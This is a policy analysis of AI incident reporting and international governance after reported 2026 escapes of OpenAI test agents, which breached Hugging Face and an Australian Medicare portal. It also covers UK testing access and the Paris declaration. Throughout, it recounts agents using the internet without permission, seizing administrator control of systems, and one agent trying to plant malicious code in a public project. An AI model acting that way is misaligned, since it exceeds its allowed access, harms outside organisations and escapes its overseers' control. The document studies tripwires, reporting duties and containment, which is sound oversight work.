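ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks by then, but it reported the breach by email to a mailbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

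The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and the agency's security staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute all heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

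Australia had no reporting deadline for OpenAI to miss. The Czech technology magazine Computertrends, in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, describes disclosure of such incidents as entirely up to the companies.

### What the Venice measures would have changed

#### Tripwires

A tripwire could have helped Hugging Face most, because OpenAI had at least three warnings before the breach. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI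 resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to suspend such tests whenever an agent gained unauthorized access, and to resume them only with a national authority's agreement. The staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide whether to suspend the tests. The tests would not have restarted two days after the discovery of 5 July unless an official had agreed that the repair was good enough. The breach of 11 July would probably not have happened, though an official might have mistakenly trusted the repair, as the company did.

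Much would depend on the wording of the rule. The activity that responders saw on 27 June was inside OpenAI's own network, so a tripwire that covered only outside systems might not have gone off. The unauthorised internet use of 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, would have triggered the rule whether or not it covered internal systems. Reports of such activity also have to reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of what the agents were doing.

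OpenAI has since promised to write a list of behaviours that its staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. This would work much like a tripwire, though nothing suggests that the idea came from the Venice proposals. The main difference is that OpenAI writes the list alone. The published outline of the new protocol mentions notifying affected parties but not governments.

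A tripwire would have done little about the agent's access to the Medicare portal in June, because nobody was monitoring for the event that should have triggered it. A general halt after 26 May might have prevented the access by accident. But the agent was answering research questions rather than taking a hacking test, and a sensible rule could well have allowed that work to continue.

#### A duty to report

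Reporting deadlines would have made the clearest difference in Australia. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a 72-hour limit like New York's would have required a notice by 15 August, 26 days before the actual one, and a 15-day limit like California's would have required it by 27 August, two weeks before the actual one. Neither deadline could have shortened the 54 days during which OpenAI had nothing to report.

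A company could also argue that the reporting period does not start until it has validated the facts. Under the European code of practice, a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the period for some incidents, which weakens that argument.

A duty to report only after harm to outsiders would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. A duty to report near misses could have produced a report before the breach, because agents had already taken over an internal system by 5 July. The report would have been due on 8 July with a 72-hour deadline, on 10 July, the day before the breach, with a five-day deadline, and on 20 July with a 15-day deadline, when OpenAI was already on the phone to Hugging Face. Even the shortest deadline would have left officials only three days to read a technical report, understand it and persuade OpenAI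 to stop.

#### Registration

Registration would have helped least. A register of models on the market would have omitted the internal prototype. Even if the prototype had been registered, Hugging Face could not have used the register to find out whose agent was in its systems, because an intruding agent does not identify itself.

The emergency contacts in a register might have been more useful than the list of models. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July about customer data. If an official had asked them to compare evidence that day, and Hugging Face had already found the server address, the two companies could have identified the agents three days sooner. In the Australian case, a named government contact would have prevented the day-and-a-half delay while the email sat unread.

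#### Contingency plans

The tabled messages are a good argument for a contingency plan inside the Australian government. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his staff had concentrated on confirming and closing the flaw. The minister's office replied that the institute should get some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". With a plan, officials would have known from the start whom to tell, and the nine days might have been cut to about one.

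The plan would also have had to settle who speaks to the public. The security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons while his team was checking its logs, but his stance shows that a government can have its own motives for keeping an incident quiet.

The global contingency plan the signatories wanted would have added little to either response. The agents ran mostly on machines that OpenAI controlled, and the company could switch them off without asking anyone.

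An international alert after 20 July might have helped a little. It was public knowledge from 21 July that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, but Services Australia still did not find the June access. An alert would have needed to include specific traces that officials could search for in their logs, and at that point OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare incident in its own logs.

### What the institutes did

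The Australian AI Safety Institute joined the response late but had a larger role afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the institute ran the government's rapid review with the prime minister's department, the Signals Directorate and other bodies. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but not its findings. Under the planned law, the institute would independently assess the safety of models and a new regulator would impose penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

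Britain's institute also had an incident, separate from the OpenAI breaches. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists 19 actions that agents took beyond what its testers had allowed, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. The incident complicates the Venice scheme, in which the national authority receives the reports, because an authority that tests dangerous systems can also cause an incident and would then need to report it to someone else.

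No safety institute led the published outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the decision of 27 June, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of that decision, which matters most to the case for a tripwire.

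The EU's AI Office was probably among the authorities OpenAI notified. Whether it told the network's other members is not public.

The accounts that supply these dates mention no role for the network as a body, whether in issuing, receiving or coordinating a warning. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the affected software's maker, other companies whose services the agents had used, a security firm and the outside researchers. The Australian timeline up to the evening of 19 September lists only contacts among Australian offices and with OpenAI.

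That is weak evidence that it did nothing. OpenAI's description of its response also leaves out the notice to the EU, which was sent. Informal calls between institutes would not appear in these accounts either.

### An international channel or better national law

The Medicare breach supports the case for an international channel because it crossed a border and the warning came only 83 days later. An American company decided when to tell a foreign government and whom to tell, and it sent the warning to a mailbox. Under the Venice scheme, the American authority would have heard first and then called a counterpart in Canberra who was expecting such calls. Australia joined more than 20 countries on 21 September in backing a call for control of the most advanced models, and three days later Albanese used the breach to support that cause at the United Nations, as The Straits Times reports.

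On the other reading, the intrusions were failures of engineering and disclosure, which ordinary law can deal with. OpenAI's own tools produced alerts in June and early July, which its staff misjudged. GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to existing American state and EU rules and no new international body. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. The brief also recommends legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and better ways of attributing an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face between 13 and 20 July.

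Australia is moving the same way. Its review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. Albanese has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) noted on 18 September, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, that the proposed national standards already included a duty to report "rogue" incidents, so the idea did not come from the breach. According to Computertrends, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a law.

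Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out making it compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) also reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, are drafting a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent incidents and preserve the records.

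The dates support using national law rather than an international channel. Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the intrusion, and an Australian reporting duty could have removed most of the 29 days it then took to warn Australia. Australia was responsible for the last 14 days of delay. An international channel would have addressed the same 29 days as the reporting duty, but with an extra step, because the warning would have passed through Washington first.

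National law is weaker when the useful information concerns a near miss in another country. A report on the events of 5 July would have gone to regulators in California or the EU, if it had gone anywhere, and they would not have had to tell the Australian government that OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environments. National law is also weaker against a developer that does not care about the regulator. OpenAI sells its products in Australia and apologised when the breach became public. If the agent had belonged to a company with no Australian business, a fine would have been hard to collect and the company might never have sent an email. Australia would then have needed help from that company's government, and if the company were Chinese, the network could not have provided a counterpart in China to contact.

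## The White House request that kept new models from British testers

Even allies in the network could not rely on each other's help. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two American developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Britain coordinates the network and the United States helped to found it, but neither founding text requires members to share access to models. The White House soon relented, but British testers still need permission that others can withdraw.

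### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with advanced hacking skills and relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not let the British institute test the model before its release. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays that comparable American organisations did get access. In June a British minister had boasted to the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

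The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Mint quotes him as saying the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before release. This is reassuring only if the models it misses are minor, and version numbers are a poor guide to that. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%.

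A likely explanation emerged on 24 September. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, both unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried.

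The senior official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official's other reasons were that "they're American companies" and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

It is unclear how long that policy had existed. In June the same office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. But the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American officials had already finished testing Astra by then, but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. Testing second matters little if the developer waits for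 both governments before releasing a model. Anthropic did not wait with Mythos 5.1, so the British institute could not test it before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan said in a speech the next day that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit.

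| Claim | Basis in the press | On the record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times | De Zoete, in his letter |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed officials, one American and one British, and another unnamed person | Nobody directly |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's inference from what Anthropic did and wrote | Nobody |
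| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph | Narayan, who said Britain would keep its access |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | The Telegraph | Narayan credited talks around a summit with King Charles III |

Politico's inference is consistent with Anthropic's announcement of the model, in which the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* goes further and states that the request led Anthropic to keep the model from British officials. That may be true, but the request became public more than three weeks after the model came out, and nobody has published the date it was made.

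The length of the restriction is uncertain for the same reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request already covered Mythos 5.1 on its release, the restriction lasted at least 40 days.

### Testing by consent

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The institute became a directorate of a government ministry, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power.

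The public may not learn of a refusal. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their latest models. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested. Without a published list, outsiders cannot tell how often companies refuse access.

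Consent also affects the quality of the tests. The institute could buy an ordinary subscription to a public model, but it would come with safeguards that block many of the hacking tasks the institute wants to try. The safeguards were off when the institute ran two OpenAI models against a simulated company network in late 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

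The AI Security Institute can test open models without anyone's permission. It has tested two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported that they were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a tester limited to open models would first see abilities like those of Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, is owned by one.

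The US government also tests models by agreement. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which first signed up in 2024. But the government also controls exports. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the department lifted the last controls after 18 days.

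A developer that had gone through this in June could hardly treat a White House request in September as optional, and the British government could not make a comparable threat.

### Would a legal mandate reach a foreign developer?

The Venice signatories wanted states to require audits with sufficient access. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, similarly argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach, in a letter of 4 September titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

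Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, much as the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market. American developers with British customers would then have a commercial reason to comply. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays in Greek Politico's account that the companies had to choose between keeping their models from the institute and risking the administration's displeasure. Under a British law, they could have told the White House that they could not launch in Britain without the test.

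A law tied to the British market would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered that model only to American organisations. Parliament could tie the duty to something else, such as having an office in Britain, but a company could avoid it by moving that office abroad.

A mandate would also be weak if the developer's own government forbade the transfer. The June order covered all foreign nationals, including British civil servants. If Britain demanded a model that the United States had barred from export, an American company would almost certainly obey the American order. Britain could then fine the company or ban its products, but a ban would hurt British users at least as much as the developer.

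The European Union's experience also suggests that a large market does not guarantee access. The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Office, not ENISA, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

Mutual recognition under the Venice framework would avoid some of these problems. If American law required an audit of Anthropic's models, Britain could accept the result without needing an early copy. But British officials would have to trust the audit until there was a way to verify it. They would also need an American government willing to pass such a law, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

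### Who should test first

The American argument is strongest for models that are good at hacking. If a new model can find flaws in software that federal agencies use, the agencies need to repair those flaws before an attacker gets a similar model. Every additional organisation with early access, even a friendly one, adds to the risk that somebody will steal the model or accidentally let its agents act beyond their limits. The British institute had such an accident in July, when agents in its own tests exceeded their permissions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents.

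According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, an executive order in early June, before the dispute, had already provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models for the US government alone, ahead of any other trusted partner. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web suggests that officials who see it that way could view a British-led group of institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

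However, the US government could set a deadline for its own review so that Britain would not wait indefinitely, or let British testers start at the same time under strict security. The review it was planning in August applied only to closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports. American agencies would therefore get no head start on an open model, which foreign governments and criminals can download on the day it is released.

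The British government argued that early testing by both countries protects both. In a written answer in March, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. The government making this claim funds the institute, and it is hard to tell how many of the flaws the developers or American officials would have found anyway. But the repairs protected American users as well as British ones.

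A second team could also plausibly find flaws that the first had missed, since three institutes' scores for a single model differed widely in the network's first joint test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the British institute, whose help the White House gave up, has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

The institute's later work shows how testing can help defenders. With help from the American security company SpecterOps, it spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The simulation had no human defenders and lacked some standard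 Windows protections, so the result does not show that the models could reliably break into a well-defended company, but it did give companies in both countries a reason to check their defences.

### What the reversal settled

American developers can now give the British institute early access without defying the White House, according to the Telegraph's account in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. They are not required to do so. Parliament passed no law, and there is no sign of a written agreement between the two governments. The White House did not immediately comment on the reversal, so the assurance on record comes from the British side. Bloomberg described the outcome as preferential access for Britain, and nothing suggests the other members of the network received the same promise.

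Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. When Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In September, McBride had called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious".

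The evidence since then is incomplete. The institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December and plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So OpenAI was still cooperating, though it is unclear whether the institute tested the model before its release. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and its page for the model does not mention British testing.

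## Renewed calls for an international body and the Paris declaration of 2026

On 13 October 2026, two days after the press reported the White House's reversal on British testing, hundreds of scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a record of escapes. The Venice signatories had wanted a body with a wider remit, and participants in the next dialogue, in Shanghai, had repeated their request. In November, nine governments signed a declaration in Paris. They agreed on many points about testing but very few about an international body.

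### The Shanghai statement

Thirty-two people signed the statement of the fourth dialogue, which met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to the summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, they called for safety assurance from developers and for systems that are safe by design. They also wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on what AI may do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

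The tone was more urgent than in Venice. The signatories wrote that some current systems already show the ability and the inclination to undermine their makers' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. (Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive signed the statement.)

The organisers also described a different job for the body. Their summary does not mention model registration, tripwires, contingency plans or penalties, though the signatories may still have supported these measures. Red lines for actions, like tripwires based on events, don't depend on measuring capability, but a state would still need some way to find out what another country's systems had done.

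Neither of the Singaporean officials who had linked the Venice statement to the future network signed the Shanghai statement. Its signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that collects voluntary safety commitments from Chinese companies. The participants then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The dialogue had therefore moved a little closer to the Chinese government and further from the network.

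The day after the dialogue ended, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a provisional seat in Shanghai. Its announced goals were mainly to share the benefits of AI and narrow the gap between countries. An action plan from the same conference came closer to the Venice proposals by including emergency response, a framework for sharing threat information, and shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. But the conference issued the plan, not the central government, and Concordia AI found no agency named to carry it out. A year later, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) again backed systems for "risk warning and emergency response", which the network's members had not done even on paper.

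Other scientists and campaigners took up parts of the same agenda. In September 2025, the *red lines* appeal called for an international agreement between governments on clear and verifiable limits. The dialogue met again in London in 2026 and issued a declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

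*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responded to the escapes of AI agents from test environments. The number of signatories grew quickly, from more than 200 in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* to 463 from 34 countries in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* and 499 by 19 October in InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Among them were Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had also signed in Venice. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, another signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security.

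They made three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely, and at first disconnect them from the internet by default.
2. An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving such models outside access, and should record containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

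The default of disconnection depends on a model's capabilities, whatever the model is being used for. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing research, but if its model counted as cyber-capable, the default would have kept it offline. Read literally, the default would also stop a developer from selling such a model over the internet. The signatories probably meant it to apply only until the body had written its standards, since they wrote "initially" and wanted those standards to allow internet access.

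This body would be narrower than the Venice design, but its reporting duty would be firmer. It would have no model register, tripwires or contingency plans, and the signatories did not ask for safety cases. But developers would report to it directly, whereas the Venice signatories relied on domestic authorities coordinating with one another. The duty would also cover models in testing, so OpenAI could not have argued that its internal prototype was outside the rules. Publication is also new, as the Venice signatories never said that anyone outside government should see the reports.

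The signatories did not set a deadline or define a containment failure. OpenAI's agents plainly got past their limits when they used the internet without permission in May, for example, but the company might have denied that this was a "security incident".

The proposed body would write standards and keep records, and the signatories proposed no penalties, so BetaKit overstates the proposal by calling the body a regulator. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) notes that the letter gives nobody legal power over a laboratory. It also quotes Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, who compared the body's work to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He said countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

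#### Who disagreed

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. The letter is largely compatible with that view, since its signatories accept that the incidents can be seen as ordinary security lapses and ask for stronger containment as well as research on models' behaviour. An engineer who agreed with LeCun could still want a shared record of failures.

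Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said four days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Her claim is harder to defend for models that developers use only internally, and the Act does not oblige the EU to warn other governments. The Trump administration objected more broadly to any binding regulation that might slow innovation while the United States competes with China, and preferred a voluntary code, according to NDTV.

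### The Paris declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

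#### Who signed and who did not

The Dutch publication lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Some press reports listed fewer states. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and added a tenth company, Sakana AI. ABC Color reported that all three governments took part in the meeting, so they may have signed later. The difference over Sakana AI remains unexplained.

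The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either, and the official list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. InfoCom describes escapes or intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot AI during tests. Of these four companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. In a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced, Macron wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", which overstates the support given these absences.

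Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. The European Union did not sign, nor did Australia, where the Medicare breach had occurred weeks earlier.

#### The clauses against the Venice proposals

| Paris clause | Strength of the promise | Venice counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | "Committed to establishing" | Comparable national frameworks with thresholds | Partly present: no thresholds |
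| Role for the network | "Recognize" what it can do | International body of safety authorities | Absent: no new powers or duties |
| Shared public repository | "Agree to publish" findings | Disclosure about models | Partly present: non-sensitive findings only |
| National oversight with third-party evaluation | "Commit to ensure" compliance | Safety cases and independent audits | Partly present: neither safety cases nor audits |
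| Disclosure by developers | "Commit to disclose" | Registration and disclosure | Partly present: no register |
| Shutdown mechanisms | "Commit to implement" | Tripwires and automatic checks | Partly present: no agreed trigger |
| Alert systems | "Committed to" sharing and reporting | Incident reporting | Partly present: no recipient or deadline |
| Cooperation mechanism | "Recognize the value" of exploring one | International body | Absent |

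#### Evaluation and the repository

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. It would focus on loss of control and on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks overlap with the Beijing red lines, but the signatories set no limits that models must not cross. They agreed to measure the risks but did not require a safety case or any other response to a worrying result.

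The Paris declaration mentions the network of national AI safety institutes by name and recognises that it can help make methods and results comparable and available to more countries. The network's members were already doing roughly this. The declaration does not put the network in charge of the framework or give it money or staff.

The repository is a newer idea. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols, benchmarks and risk assessments. In their joint tests, the network's members had hidden which model got which score, so publishing results by name would be progress. But the signatories did not say who decides what is sensitive or who runs the repository. It would hold test results, whereas the Venice signatories had suggested central databases of incidents.

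#### Oversight and shutdown

The declaration's strongest commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. The standards would apply throughout a model's life, including training and release, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. This comes close to the second Venice proposal.

Its requirements depend on each country's authorities. If a government has set no standards, developers there have nothing to comply with, and a government could "recognise" a standard that the industry wrote. Third-party evaluation is also a weaker requirement than an audit.

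Developers make a weaker promise, to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Britain's existing arrangements are voluntary, so Anthropic could withhold another model from British testers, as it did Mythos 5.1, without breaking that promise.

The commitment on shutdown has fewer qualifications. Developers promised mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop the models they control, including during training and internal use. But in July OpenAI was able to stop its agents and had no rule about when to do so, and the signatories did not write one. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, the developers only acknowledged the risk that users remove the safeguards.

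Governments recognised the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Neither passage has a close counterpart in the Venice proposals. The nearest idea in the text IDAIS published is that AI engineers might have an individual duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. A whistleblower channel would help an engineer act on such a duty.

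#### Alerts and the missing body

All signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, such as those for cybersecurity. They also want common categories of incident and timely information about "precursor signals", which could include near misses. Such a system could have carried a warning about the events of 5 July before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

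But the signatories did not set a specific time limit for "timely". They also did not say who would receive an alert, or whether they would pass it to a country that had not signed.

On the international body, they recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They do not promise to create one, and the wording barely commits them to exploring the idea. Their promises get weaker as the subject shifts from a company's own computers to relations between governments.

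Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The presidency presented the declaration as the first to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety commitments around the Seoul summit, so the main change is that they joined governments in promising to share warnings.

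### Washington, Beijing and the G20

The United States and China, the two largest absentees from Paris, had agreed on an arrangement of their own. On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, the Chinese government called the arrangement the China–US AI dialogue. The two sides were to hold a further exchange by November.

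The channel links rivals, which brings it closer to the Venice proposal in that respect than anything the network has produced. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory into American systems, officials would at least have an agreed way to talk about it. But the governments have not published a definition of an incident or a duty to report one. American officials would also need a developer to report the incident to them first, under standards that were still unfinished in mid-November. Other countries benefit only if Washington or Beijing chooses to pass on a warning.

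Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. According to Libnanews, his government wants to advance international standards while encouraging useful applications, such as research on cancer and dementia. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so Britain could use the presidency to discuss common standards with governments that did not join the Paris declaration.

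It would need their agreement, since the G20 works by consensus and cannot compel its members. In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain may well find it easier to get agreement on how to test models than on when to stop one.

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. According to BetaKit, the board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include mechanisms for reporting incidents. This is the closest any government has come to proposing the Venice body. It goes further in one way, because the Venice signatories left approval of a release to each state. Two months later, Canada signed a declaration that only raised the possibility of a mechanism.

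Some in the industry also want a new institution. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to develop risk benchmarks with help from the US government, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But Google did not join the Paris declaration.

### How close these come to emergency agreements

| Arrangement | Parties | Duties | Deadlines | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice proposal | States, through their safety authorities | Registration, reporting, tripwires, contingency plans | None given | Possible loss of market access, later |
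| Paris declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of findings and alerts | None | None |
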